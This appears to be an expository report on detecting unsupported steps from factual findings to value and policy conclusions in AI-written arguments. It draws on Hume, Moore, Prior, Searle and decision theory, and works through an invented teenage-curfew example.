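# Detecting unsupported steps from facts to values and policies in AI-written arguments

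## What the step from fact to recommendation is, and what detecting it requires

An argument for a policy usually joins claims about how things are to a claim about what somebody should do. Philosophers have debated since the eighteenth century how and when facts can support such a recommendation. The question now has practical importance because language models can write persuasive text full of accurate findings, and a fact-checker can confirm every finding without examining whether they support the recommendation. Detecting an unsupported step means finding where the argument moves from findings to a recommendation and judging whether any stated or safely assumed premise justifies that move.

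Consider this argument, which uses an invented figure: "A night-time driving curfew prevents 3 serious injuries a year per 10,000 teenagers, so the state should impose one." Even if the figure were correct, backed by good research and cited accurately, a reader could accept it and still ask why the state should act on it.

### The parts of the argument

The clause before "so" is a descriptive statement, one about how things are, were or will be. Descriptive statements include causal claims ("prevents" is a causal verb) and forecasts, such as the claim that a curfew would prevent as many injuries in a state that has never had one. The clause after "so" is a normative statement, one about what is good, right or required. Normative statements include value statements and policy statements. Value statements are judgments that something is good, bad, fair or important, such as "teenagers' freedom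 to travel at night is important". Policy statements are claims that somebody should or should not adopt some action, rule or law. The curfew argument ends in a policy statement and contains no explicit value statement.

A sentence's wording doesn't reliably show which of these types it belongs to. *How (not) to argue about is/ought inferences in the cognitive sciences* (Quintelier and Zijlstra, 2014) gives the example "the streets ought to be wet because it is raining", which contains an "ought" but only predicts the state of the streets. A sentence can also recommend a law without using "should", as in "A curfew is long overdue".

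Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. The injury figure does not entail that the state should impose a curfew. Somebody who thinks the gain is too small to justify keeping all 10,000 teenagers off the road at night may be mistaken, but does not contradict the figure. The argument lacks a bridge premise, the normative premise that would make the conclusion follow from the stated facts. One candidate is "the state should impose any measure that prevents at least 3 serious injuries a year per 10,000 teenagers". This makes the conclusion follow, but it also commits the writer to many other measures, possibly including a ban on teenage driving at any hour. Almost everyone would accept a weaker premise, "preventing serious injuries is good", but the curfew does not follow from it, because it does not specify what the state may restrict to prevent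 injuries. Such arguments are easily accepted, arguably in large part because the reader supplies the weaker premise, agrees with it, and does not notice that the conclusion needs the stronger one.

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Lander University's teaching text *Enthymemes* describes the missing statement as implied but not declared. The term goes back to Aristotle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme* explains that his advice to keep such arguments short does not require them to be logically incomplete. This report uses the traditional sense, in which a premise is missing. Enthymemes are common in ordinary speech, and most are harmless. The defect this report addresses is the "descriptive-to-normative leap", a step from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion that they do not support without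 a further premise, where the argument neither states that premise nor can take it for granted.

### What Hume asked for

The classic description of the step from fact to recommendation is a paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume writes that in every system of morality he had read, the author reasons for some time in the ordinary way about the existence of God or about human affairs, using "is" and "is not". Then Hume is surprised to find that every proposition uses "ought" or "ought not" instead. He calls this change "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence". Since "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he wants authors to point out the change and explain it. He also wants them to give a reason for what seems inconceivable to him, how this new relation can be deduced from others that are entirely different from it.

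Hume is demanding an explanation here. Later philosophers turned this into a stronger thesis, often called "Hume's Law", that no evaluative conclusion validly follows from purely factual premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes that as the dominant twentieth-century interpretation, and says that few passages in Hume have caused more controversy. On one rival reading, he denies only that moral properties can be proved demonstratively, and leaves room for probable arguments from facts to moral conclusions. On another, he is discussing how people first discover virtue and vice, which takes feeling as well as reasoning.

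Current writing tends to ignore these differences. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on giving AI systems human values, presents the strong thesis as Hume's observation and adds that the transition needs a "normative bridge premise" which no further facts can supply. Quintelier and Zijlstra credit Hume with proposing such a premise, but his paragraph only asks for a reason and leaves its form open. The bridge premise is better seen as later logicians' answer to that request.

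Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011) helps explain why the strong thesis is plausible. Logicians of Hume's day commonly held that a valid conclusion contains nothing that was not already in the premises. If "ought" appears only in the conclusion, logic alone cannot have put it there. On this account, the point is not specific to morality. "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" is also not valid by logic alone until somebody adds the definition of a bachelor. Philosophers have offered counterexamples to the thesis, and Pigden himself restricts it to conclusions in which the "ought" is not vacuous.

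Hume's modest demand is enough for a detector, which has to notice the change from "is" to "ought" and look for the reason given for it. It doesn't have to settle whether every such inference is invalid. Hume called the change "imperceptible", so it may be hard to notice.

### Errors that resemble the leap

The curfew argument could also go wrong in other ways. The figure could be false: perhaps the study found 0.3 injuries and the writer misplaced the decimal point. A fact-checker with access to the study can catch that. Or the figure could rest on a correlation. If states with curfews have fewer injured teenagers, the reason may be that fewer teenagers there own cars, in which case the data don't show that curfews prevent the injuries. That mistake is a step from one descriptive statement, an observed association, to another, a causal claim, so an expert in research methods can find it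 without considering what the state should do. Correcting either error still leaves the step from fact to recommendation unsupported. These errors can occur together, so a system that finds a bad statistic still needs to check the rest of the argument.

Moore's naturalistic fallacy is the error people most often confuse with the leap. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argues that "good", like "yellow", names something simple and therefore indefinable. Certain vibrations of light accompany yellow, but they are not what anyone means by the word. Similarly, all good things may share some further property, but philosophers who found such a property were wrong to think they had defined "good". Moore tests a proposed definition by asking whether the thing it describes is good. If the question still makes sense, the definition has failed.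 A campaigner who says that "good policy" means "policy that reduces injuries" therefore commits the fallacy, but one who says only that reducing injuries is good does not, because Moore has no objection to calling pleasure good as long as nobody offers that as the meaning of the word.

So Hume's paragraph concerns inference, while Moore's argument concerns definition. Pigden calls the belief that they are equivalent "simply a mistake" and points out that Hume himself defined virtue by the approval it draws from a spectator. The mistake has persisted, and Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, found at least eight alleged errors called the "naturalistic fallacy", among them moving from "is" to "ought", assuming that whatever is natural is good, and offering an explanation where a justification is due. The philosopher John Searle, whom *Is Hume's Law a valid argument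 against empirical bioethics?* (2025) quotes at length, uses Moore's label for the inference from facts to values. So does the model that acts as adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), where AI agents argue for rival philosophical positions. When a dataset or model reports a "naturalistic fallacy", readers cannot tell from the label alone which error is meant.

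The reverse error infers a fact from a value: "It would be unfair to keep teenagers off the roads at night, so curfews cannot really reduce injuries." Even if a curfew is unfair, that does not affect how many injuries it prevents. Sorting the statements by type also exposes this error, but fixing it requires evidence about whether curfews reduce injuries, rather than a value premise.

### Borrowed authority

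A citation in the curfew argument supports the injury figure but not the recommendation. Because the two share a sentence, a reader who trusts the source may credit both. Writers on science policy recognized this pattern well before language models. Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, accepts scientists who campaign openly and calls theirs a noble role in a democracy. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which scientists present themselves as neutral while using their scientific authority to advocate. Pielke (2010), in *Stealth Issue Advocacy*, adds that people then come to see scientific advice simply as politics. Robert Lackey describes "normative science" as information shaped by an "assumed, usually unstated, preference" for some policy, and thinks the average reader is unlikely to notice the underlying advocacy. Pielke's account depends on what scientists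 intend, so Lackey's is easier to apply to machine-written text, where an unstated preference can shape an argument whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

Experiments give some support to the idea that citations in AI-written answers raise trust by more than they justify. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 online participants each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers carried no citation, one or five, and for some participants the citations were links drawn at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but five citations raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and a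 check meant only hovering the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. When they checked a random link, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no citation. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment on a large sample representative of the US population, likewise found that links and citations increased trust in AI search even when they were wrong or invented.

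Both experiments measured trust in answers. Neither tested whether a citation for a fact makes people accept a recommendation attached to it, though it is reasonable to infer that it does. An unsupported step from fact to recommendation would be harder for readers to notice than an invented reference, which they can discover by looking it up. A reader who looks up the reference in the curfew argument finds the figure exactly as stated, and may become more confident in the conclusion.

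### The four jobs of a detector

To detect an unsupported step from fact to recommendation, a system has to classify each statement as a fact, value or policy, identify the missing premise, decide whether the argument may leave that premise unstated, and report the result.

Detection starts with classifying each statement by type, because the leap from fact to recommendation is a step between types. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, provides a working scheme. Its software labels premises as factual, forecast or evaluative, among other types, and records which premises lead to which others and which do so jointly. The scheme reports evaluations of actions and outcomes under one heading. That would be too coarse for the curfew argument, where "fewer injuries would be good" rates an outcome, "the state should impose a curfew" recommends an action, and part of the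 gap lies between the two.

Recovering the unstated premise is difficult because some premise can always be added to make the argument valid. For example, adding the premise "If a curfew prevents 3 serious injuries a year per 10,000 teenagers, the state should impose one" makes the argument valid but does not identify the value at stake. A useful reconstruction states a principle that the writer could plausibly hold and that a reader could dispute.

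The detector must then judge what the audience already accepts. "The pan is on fire, so you should turn off the gas" also lacks a normative premise, and a system that objected to it would object to nearly all practical advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the argument that the Scythians have no flute players because they have no vines. It omits the premise that flute players live only where there is wine, which hardly anyone would find evident, so the argument would probably persuade nobody. Listeners notice that gap, but they may miss the one in the curfew argument because they accept a premise very similar to the one it needs.

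The debates in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* show how this judgement can go wrong. One agent openly stated its bridge premise, that practices that align with an essential structure of lived experience are justified. The adjudicator still ruled that the agent had failed to close the is-ought gap, because it had not defended the premise. That criticism may be fair, but defending a stated premise weakly is a different fault from leaving it out, and readers can at least see what to dispute when the premise is stated. Opponents made the same charge against every agent's normative claims, and the adjudicator upheld it nearly every time. The paper takes this as a sign that the is-ought problem constrains all positions impartially, but an adjudicator that upheld nearly every such charge regardless of its merit would produce the same record. Distinguishing between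 these explanations requires testing the adjudicator on arguments where the charge is wrong.

The system should report only what it has found. A leap does not show that the conclusion is false, and a night-time curfew might be an excellent law. A helpful note would point out that the figure shows what a curfew prevents, and that the recommendation also assumes this gain is worth the restriction on every teenager who drives at night. The same finding could instead trigger a monitor, a system that checks a model's output or visible reasoning while the model is in use and flags, annotates or blocks it. A needless note wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time, but blocking the text requires much more confidence that people actually dispute the missing premise.

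## When facts can support a normative conclusion

The simplest detector would flag every argument with only descriptive premises and a normative conclusion. It would catch the curfew argument, but it would also flag sound advice such as "these mushrooms are poisonous, so you shouldn't eat them". Philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about cases where the step from "is" to "ought" looks sound. Some are logicians' constructions that nobody would use to persuade anyone, but others occur in everyday arguments, and a useful detector must not flag those.

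### The thesis and its conditions

The simple detector applies Hume's Law, the thesis that no normative conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. As stated, the thesis is false on logical grounds. Contradictory premises entail every sentence, including normative ones. A truth of logic, such as "either the state ought to impose a curfew or it is not the case that it ought to", follows from any premises. Morscher (2016), in *The Descriptive-Normative Dichotomy and the So Called Naturalistic Fallacy*, therefore restricts the thesis. The descriptive premises must be consistent, and the conclusion must be purely normative, with no descriptive part, and must not be a truth of logic.

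Morscher sketches a proof of the restricted thesis for standard systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The premises can be true together, so they are all true in some possible situation, such as one where the injury figure in the curfew argument is correct. The conclusion is not a truth of logic, so it is false in some possible situation, such as one where the state has no duty to impose a curfew. In a third possible situation, the figure is correct and the state has no such duty. The premises are then true and the conclusion false, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

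The proof assumes that any set of facts can be combined with any set of duties. A formal language allows this because it has a separate symbol for obligation, but Morscher holds that nobody can separate facts from duties so sharply in a natural language. The separation can fail in formal logic too. Some systems include the law that "ought" implies "can", and in those systems "it is impossible to check every car" entails "nobody is obliged to check every car". People argue about policy this way: "The police cannot enforce a curfew, so the state has no duty to impose one." A detector would do better to check whether "cannot" here means "impossible" or merely "expensive" than to flag the argument for drawing a conclusion about duty from a fact.

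A sentence can contain a normative word and still be purely descriptive. Morscher points out that "John said that euthanasia is forbidden" only states what John said. Likewise, "the medical association recommends a curfew" only states what the association recommends. A writer who concludes from this that the state should impose a curfew also relies on the premise that the association's recommendations should be followed. A detector that only searched for words like "recommends" would wrongly record that value premise as stated.

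### Prior's dilemma

The logician Arthur Prior published the best-known attack on the thesis in 1960. Let F be any descriptive sentence and N any normative one. The symbol ∨ means "or", in the sense that at least one of the two sentences is true, and ¬ means "not". Two elementary inferences are valid:

- Adding an alternative: from F, infer F ∨ N.
- Eliminating an alternative: from F ∨ N and ¬F, infer N.

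In the usual illustration, F is "tea-drinking is common in England" and N is "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". The dilemma is how to classify the mixed sentence F ∨ N, because either classification allows a valid inference from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion. If F ∨ N is normative, the inference is from F to F ∨ N. If it is descriptive, the inference is from F ∨ N and ¬F to N, since ¬F is also descriptive.

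Prior's dilemma can't be used to show that New Zealanders ought to be shot. Inferring "F or New Zealanders ought to be shot" from the factual sentence F requires F to be true. Inferring "New Zealanders ought to be shot" from that disjunction requires F to be false, so the two inferences can't both have true premises. However, the dilemma does refute the thesis that facts alone never entail a normative conclusion, if every sentence is classified as either factual or normative. A detector that uses this classification has the same problem.

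Pigden's repair refines a principle from Hume's day, the conservativeness of logic, which holds that a valid conclusion adds nothing to its premises. He returns to it in *Barriers to Entailment* (2025), his review of a book by the philosopher Gillian Russell for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. His test is to replace what the conclusion says ought to be done and see whether the argument is still valid. If tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. It follows just as well if "shot" is replaced with "praised and pampered", or with anything else, so Pigden does not count the conclusion as really moral. The replacement fails when an argument starts from the either-or statement about shooting and rules out the tea-drinking option, because it then follows that New Zealanders ought to be shot, but not that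 they ought to be pampered. The "ought" matters in that argument, but it was already in a premise, so the conclusion was not derived from facts alone.

Under this repair, whether a sentence counts as moral depends on its role in the inference. F ∨ N does not count as moral when it follows from F, but it does when it serves as a premise and supplies an "ought" that the argument uses. A detector that labels sentences one at a time and then looks for a change of label would miss this, so it has to examine the inference as well. The repair also covers only what follows by logic alone, so it leaves open whether the meaning of a word could justify inferring an obligation from a fact.

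Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, observed that Prior's trick also works against theses outside ethics, such as the thesis that particular facts never entail a universal claim. Seeing any number of white swans does not prove that all swans are white, because another swan might not be. Yet "this swan is white" entails "this swan is white or all swans are white", which raises a similar dilemma. Restall and Russell therefore treat all such "barriers" alike. For norms, they hold the facts fixed, vary what is required, and see which sentences change from true to false. A true descriptive sentence stays true however the requirements vary, but some change in them can always make a true normative sentence false. So descriptive premises that can be true together never entail a normative conclusion, because whenever the premises and conclusion are all true, some change in the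 requirements makes the conclusion false and leaves the premises true.

On this test F ∨ N is neither descriptive nor normative. If F is true, the mixed sentence stays true however the requirements change, but if F is false, its truth depends entirely on N. The theorem does not apply to such sentences, and Brown objects in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that this is not the version of the thesis that Prior attacked, because Prior assumed that every sentence is either moral or nonmoral. The omission matters in practice because, as Morscher notes, the missing premise in an argument is usually a mixed sentence. A typical example is "if a curfew prevents that many injuries, the state should impose one." The theorem therefore covers pure recommendations but not the bridge premises that people use to reach them.

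Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, argues that even the repaired thesis is false, because "A is necessary" is descriptive and entails "A is obligatory". That entailment holds in standard deontic logic, where whatever could not be otherwise counts as obligatory, but a campaign is unlikely to depend on it. The practical outcome of the debate is that a detector needs a third category for mixed sentences.

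### Promises and other institutions

In 1964 Searle argued that the meaning of an ordinary word, "promise", does lead from a fact to an obligation. His derivation has five lines:

1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
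5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

A recording could confirm line 1, and line 5 is normative. Searle connects the lines with conditions he regards as factual, such as Jones not acting in a play, and with the claim that promising is by definition undertaking an obligation. The conclusion holds only if other things are equal, since an emergency might give Jones a better use for the money.

Critics reply that the derivation relies on accepting the institution of promising. A visiting anthropologist could report that Jones said the words, and that the local people treat those words as creating a debt, without agreeing that Jones ought to pay. If "promised" in line 2 means only that Jones did what local custom counts as promising, line 5 does not follow unless we also endorse the custom. If it means that Jones really owes the money, line 2 is no longer purely descriptive. The code of duelling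 likewise defined an insult and required the insulted man to issue a challenge, but few people today would infer that he ought to fight.

In *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (2011) and their reply to its critics, the psychologists Elqayam and Evans similarly argue that Searle's starting point is an "is-with-ought" rather than a pure "is", because a promise combines a linguistic fact with a social obligation. Searle had limited his claim to constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern, as the rules of chess do. Table manners, by contrast, only regulate eating, which would go on without them. Elqayam and Evans answer that constitutive rules define what an institution is, not what it ought to be.

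A detector does not need to flag "the governor promised parents a curfew, so she should introduce one", because nearly everybody accepts that promises create obligations, even if other reasons can outweigh them. It should flag "our family has always forbidden marriage outside the faith, so she must break off the engagement". That argument also appeals to an institution, but its likely readers disagree about whether the family's rule binds her.

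### Words that describe and judge at once

Calling a guard's treatment of prisoners cruel both describes and condemns it. Philosophers use "thick terms" for words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel", "brave", "rude" and "exploitative". The argument "The guard was cruel to the prisoners, so the guard acted badly" looks valid, and its premise could appear in an inspector's report. Some philosophers divide the meaning of "cruel" into a description (causing suffering deliberately or with indifference) and a separate disapproval, so the premise already contains a value judgement. Others, including Hilary Putnam, deny that anyone can separate the two. On their view, a person who did not understand what is bad about cruelty could not reliably tell which acts are cruel, because surgeons and dentists also knowingly cause pain.

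A detector does not have to settle this. On both accounts, the word "cruel" expresses an evaluation that readers can see and dispute, so no evaluation is hidden in the step from "cruel" to "acted badly". The detector should check the earlier step, where the writer goes from describing what the guard did to using the word "cruel".

The curfew argument contains a milder case. Philippa Foot argued that an injury involves some impairment, and that people need their hands and eyes for so much of what they want that practically everyone has reason to avoid injuring them. If she is right, "prevents 3 serious injuries" already implies the weak premise that preventing serious injuries is good, but not the stronger premise that the conclusion needs. An evaluative word therefore supplies the missing value premise only if its evaluation is strong enough to support the conclusion. A detector that treated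 any such word as a stated value premise would fail to flag the curfew argument.

We can also evaluate a thing from facts about it if we know what it is for. In Alasdair MacIntyre's example, a watch keeps very bad time and is too heavy to carry comfortably, so it is a bad watch. Nobody needs a further premise, because people agree about what watches are for. They agree much less about what a driving law is for, since some want it to minimise injuries and others want it to balance injuries against freedom of movement.

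### Oughts that depend on a goal

Elqayam and Evans distinguish the predictive "ought" in the wet-streets example from two other uses of "ought", "must" and "should". "Poverty should not exist" is evaluative, and "You must take the second exit from the roundabout" is directive. The directive assumes a destination. When the destination is stated, as in "If you want to reach the station, take the second exit", a reader can check the instruction against a map. Philosophers call this an instrumental ought, and much practical advice has this form. No bridge premise is missing, because the "if" clause states the goal.

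"If you want the fewest possible injuries, impose a curfew" is a claim about means, and evidence can bear on it directly. Without the stated goal, "Impose a curfew" becomes a recommendation to everybody, including people with other goals. The fact that somebody has the goal isn't enough to justify the recommendation either. A poisoner whose victim survives might say "I ought to have used more poison", and he may be right about the dose, but nobody would conclude that he did wrong by using too little. Even a good goal is seldom the only one. A state that wants fewer injuries may also want teenagers to be able to work evening shifts, so it can accept the claim about means and reject the curfew.

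The line between instrumental and evaluative oughts is not sharp either. Commentators on Elqayam and Evans's article objected that an apparently evaluative ought may itself serve some further value, and Elqayam and Evans conceded that the boundary may be hard to define formally. Still, a detector only needs to check whether the text states a goal, or obviously assumes one that its readers have, and whether the recommendation goes further than that goal supports. It does not need to find anyone's ultimate goal.

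### Support without entailment

In most good practical arguments, the premises support the conclusion without entailing it. An invented example is "The new drug halves deaths from this infection and has only mild side effects, so the hospital should offer it." The hospital might have an even better drug, so the conclusion is not guaranteed. But for anyone who wants patients to survive, the finding is a good reason to offer the drug, and it would be a mistake to call the argument a fallacy. Reasoning of this kind is defeasible, which means that new information, such as evidence that the drug damages the liver, can remove the support. Argumentation theorists have catalogued many such patterns as argumentation schemes, each with its own test questions.

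Quintelier and Zijlstra illustrate the idea with an object that looks red. Its appearance is a good reason to think it is red, until somebody learns that a red lamp is shining on it. They argue that many inferences from "is" to "ought" in cognitive science are also defeasible, and that critics who cite Hume against these inferences are applying the standard for deductive arguments. In one of their examples, more intelligent people more often gave the logical answer to a reasoning task. Some researchers wrote that this "suggests" people ought to reason logically in that task, without claiming that the data entailed the norm.

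This is a fair warning against demanding proof, but it does not make the value premise unnecessary. The step from looking red to being red relies on the fact that most things that look red are red, whereas the step from a drug's effects to the hospital's duty relies on the value judgment that patients' lives matter more than the drug's cost. Quintelier and Zijlstra themselves set the argument about intelligent people beside another with the same form: people with strong schizotypal traits (a tendency towards unusual beliefs and perceptions) are more likely to reason logically in a second task, so people ought not to reason logically in it. The first argument favours reasoning as the group does and the second opposes it because readers see intelligent people, but not schizotypal people, as a model to follow, and that opinion does not come from the data.

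Facts can therefore be good reasons for a policy when the writer and the readers share the value that makes them reasons. Magnus and Mandle reach a compatible conclusion in *What kind of is-ought gap*, where they argue that the thesis of a gap, in the form that matters for science and ethics, is not simply true or false as a matter of logic. Elqayam and Evans give the example of arguing that we should not fly in airplanes because human beings have a natural fear of heights. Like the argument about poisonous mushrooms, this goes from a fact to a "should". The difference is that practically everyone accepts that people should avoid being poisoned, while hardly anyone accepts, once it is stated, that people should avoid whatever they naturally fear.

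### A dispute about whether a text makes the leap

Even experts who agree on all this can disagree about whether a particular text takes an unsupported step from facts to values. Elqayam and Evans accused rational analysis of doing so. This is a research programme in psychology whose practitioners explain how people think by working out the best solution to a problem and checking whether people's behaviour comes close to it. One of its best-known applications is to Peter Wason's selection task. Participants see four cards showing A, G, 3 and 7, and the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". They have to pick the cards that would show whether the rule is true. Only an A paired with something other than a 3 breaks the rule, so classical logic requires A and 7. About 10% of participants choose those two. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that the usual choices are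 rational because they are the best way to gain information about whether the 3 depends on the A.

Elqayam and Evans reconstructed the argument behind Oaksford and Chater's programme as follows: people behave in a way that approximates Bayesian probability (the rules for revising degrees of belief as evidence arrives), this behaviour is successfully adaptive, and therefore Bayesian probability is the appropriate normative system. This argument draws a normative conclusion from two descriptive premises. In support of their reconstruction, they quoted a 2007 book in which Oaksford and Chater wrote that formal standards of rationality are "developed as part of" the explanation of data. Elqayam and Evans admitted that the argument would be valid if a normative premise were already in place. But they argued that several formal systems are equally coherent, and that Oaksford and Chater used data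 to choose among them.

In *The "is-ought fallacy" fallacy*, Oaksford and Chater (2011) replied that the charge was itself fallacious. They agreed that the three-line argument would be "fatally flawed" but denied that they or any other proponent had ever made it. Rational analysis, they wrote, starts from assumptions about a person's goal, environment and mental limits, derives the best behaviour from them, and then tests whether people behave that way. They compared this to finding the shortest route through a set of towns, which is a matter of fact once the map is given. They supported Bayesian norms separately, with proofs that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss. Elqayam and Evans responded that they were "glad to hear it" but found this hard to reconcile with the evaluative language in Oaksford and Chater's earlier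 writings.

Both sides condemned the same inference but disagreed about whether a book contained it, and its authors' own account did not settle the dispute. Authors sometimes accept the charge. Keith Stanovich had used the answers of the most able participants as a clue to the correct norm and, according to Elqayam and Evans, acknowledged that this was a naturalistic fallacy. A single academic dispute cannot show how often people would disagree about ordinary persuasive writing, which usually makes its recommendations more directly. But it does show that paraphrase can strongly affect whether a text appears to contain the leap, which is obvious in the three-line reconstruction and debatable in the original passages. A language model that summarises a text before judging it could create a leap in the same way, so a detector should quote the sentences it flags.

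### What to flag, leave or mark as contested

A detector can sort most arguments with four questions, taken in order:

1. Does the text draw a normative conclusion of its own? If it only makes a prediction or reports somebody else's recommendation, leave it.
2. Do the stated premises include a value, goal or commitment strong enough to support the conclusion? If so, leave it, even though some readers may reject that premise.
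3. If not, would the likely readers accept the missing premise, including those who oppose the conclusion? If they would, leave the argument. If they would not, flag it.
4. Would careful readers give different answers to any of these questions? If so, mark the case as contested.

The third question mentions opponents because supporters of a conclusion tend to find its missing premise obvious. Applied to some short arguments, the questions give these results:

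| Argument | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is closed, so drivers should take the tunnel." | Leave | The advice assumes only that drivers want to get across. |
| "Nothing matters more than preventing injuries, and a curfew prevents more than any other measure, so the state should impose one." | Leave | The text states its value premise, and readers can reject it. |
| "A curfew prevents 3 serious injuries a year per 10,000 teenagers, so the state should impose one." | Flag | People who accept the figure disagree about whether the gain justifies the restriction. |
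| "People naturally fear heights, so we should not fly." | Flag | Few readers would accept that people should avoid whatever they naturally fear. |
| "States with curfews are ahead of the rest on road safety." | Contested | The sentence may only compare injury rates, or it may urge other states to follow. |

For a contested case, the most useful output is the sentence itself with both readings beside it.

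## What must be added to a finding before it supports a recommendation

The curfew argument lacks a value premise, but adding one would not be enough to support a recommendation. Suppose researchers have compared states with and without a night-time driving curfew and found 3 fewer serious injuries a year per 10,000 teenagers in the states that have one. At least five things must be added to that estimate before it supports the conclusion "this state should impose a curfew". Evidence can supply some of them, and the others are value judgements.

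| Addition | What the curfew argument needs | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A causal reading | Curfews prevent the injuries, and are not just more common where injuries are rare. | Empirical |
| Application to the target population | A curfew would have a similar effect in this state. | Empirical |
| The alternatives | The curfew does better than, say, night buses or a later curfew. | Empirical for their effects, normative for which ones the state may consider |
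| The costs | Somebody has worked out what teenagers, families and the police would lose. | Empirical for the amounts, normative for what counts as a cost |
| A weighting of outcomes | Avoiding an injury matters enough to justify those losses. | Normative |

The estimate may reflect only a correlation, for instance if fewer teenagers own cars in the states with curfews. Loftus (2024) points out in *Position*, a paper on causal models in science, that X can predict Y just as accurately even if changing X would not change Y. A few recommendations don't need a causal reading. For example, a hospital deciding where to station trauma surgeons needs to know where injuries are common, whatever the reason.

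Even a real causal effect may not carry over to another place. In a state without night buses, teenagers might drive despite a curfew, so the curfew would prevent fewer injuries. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of how economists choose policies from data, Opocher (2026) notes that the standard theory assumes the people in the study and the people under the policy come from the same population. Mistakes about what caused an effect or which population it applies to are factual errors, like those in Missci, a benchmark of misrepresented science.

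Opocher's worked example shows the alternatives and costs most clearly. In an earlier experiment, Hussam, Rigol and Roth gave some small entrepreneurs a cash grant of 6,000 Indian rupees and asked entrepreneurs to rank one another's prospects. Those ranked highly gained most from the grant, and the three economists concluded that lenders would have good reason to use such rankings. Opocher points out that this leaves open whether a government should give the grant to everyone, to nobody or only to the highly ranked. He estimates that average profits would be 5,490 rupees if everyone gets the grant, 4,197 if nobody does, and 5,218 if it goes only to people over 29.5 years old and above the 71st percentile of the ranking.

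Targeting costs a quarter as much as paying everyone, and the 271-rupee difference in profits between the two is well within the margin of error. Opocher concludes that targeting keeps most of the gains at a much lower cost. That is a good argument for targeting if a government is short of money and wants higher profits. A government that wanted to help young people start businesses might reject it, because the targeting rule excludes everyone under 29.5.

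### The welfare function and regret

Decision theory has a compact way of writing down what the two governments disagree about. In Opocher's notation, a welfare function W gives each available policy d a number, W(d), which measures how good its expected results are. The best policy, d\*, is the one that maximises W:

d\* = arg max W(d)

The regret of recommending some other policy is the welfare lost by not choosing the best one:

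regret(d) = W(d\*) − W(d)

Opocher averages this loss over all the samples a study might have drawn, because researchers have to recommend a policy based on limited data. Expected regret therefore measures a research method, and a method with low expected regret can still produce a bad recommendation from an unlucky sample.

To apply this to the curfew, assume that it costs each of 10,000 teenagers 50 hours a year that they would have spent out at night. Together they lose 500,000 hours and avoid 3 serious injuries. Let v be the number of lost hours that one avoided injury is worth. If we measure welfare in hours and set it at zero for no curfew, then:

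W(curfew) = 3v − 500,000

The curfew's welfare is positive if v, the value of avoiding an injury, is more than about 166,667 hours (roughly 19 years). Someone who values avoiding an injury at 200,000 hours gets a welfare of 100,000 hours and should recommend the curfew. Someone who values it at 100,000 hours gets −200,000 and should recommend against it. They agree on the finding and the cost, but they should make opposite recommendations because they disagree about v.

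A better study or a new alternative can still change the recommendation. If a better study found that the curfew prevented 6 injuries, the threshold would fall to about 83,333 hours per injury and both people would favour the curfew. Now suppose instead that a curfew starting at midnight would prevent 2 of the 3 injuries and take only 10 hours from each teenager. At 200,000 hours per injury, its welfare is 300,000 hours, compared with 100,000 for the full curfew. The full curfew is still better than no curfew, but recommending it now has a regret of 200,000 hours.

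W has to come from outside the data. In Opocher's software, the analyst supplies it by choosing which column of the data set to use as the outcome, which in the grant example is profits. Researchers might measure v too, for instance by asking teenagers and parents how many evenings out they would give up for a given reduction in risk, but the survey would only describe what people prefer. Using it to choose a law requires the normative premise that the law should follow those preferences, and a decision about whose preferences count. Teenagers, their parents and other drivers would probably give quite different answers.

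Writers of medical guidelines have a procedure for making this judgement explicit. *Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations* describes GRADE, a system for rating evidence and recommendations, as the standard approach. Before a panel calls a recommendation strong or weak, it has to consider the balance of good and bad consequences, the quality of the evidence, the values and preferences of the people affected, and the use of resources. It should also report whose values it assumed. A language model arguing for the curfew could state its value assumption in one sentence: "This assumes that avoiding one serious injury is worth more than about 167,000 hours of teenagers' time."

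### How often research papers make the step

Researchers often follow their findings with policy recommendations. Opocher examined papers from 2015 to 2025 in five American Economic Association journals. Of the 471 empirical papers, 321 (68%) contained at least one policy recommendation. There were 517 recommendations in total.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 coded each paper from its full text. Its instructions were to be conservative but also to count implicit recommendations, where a paper "clearly suggests" an action without directly recommending it. Some of the economists might therefore deny having recommended anything. For each recommendation, the model recorded the kind of decision, the estimator, the decision rule and the type of data, but not how the paper weighed outcomes against each other. So the count shows that economists often go from a finding to a recommendation, but not whether they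 left out a value premise or had weak causal evidence.

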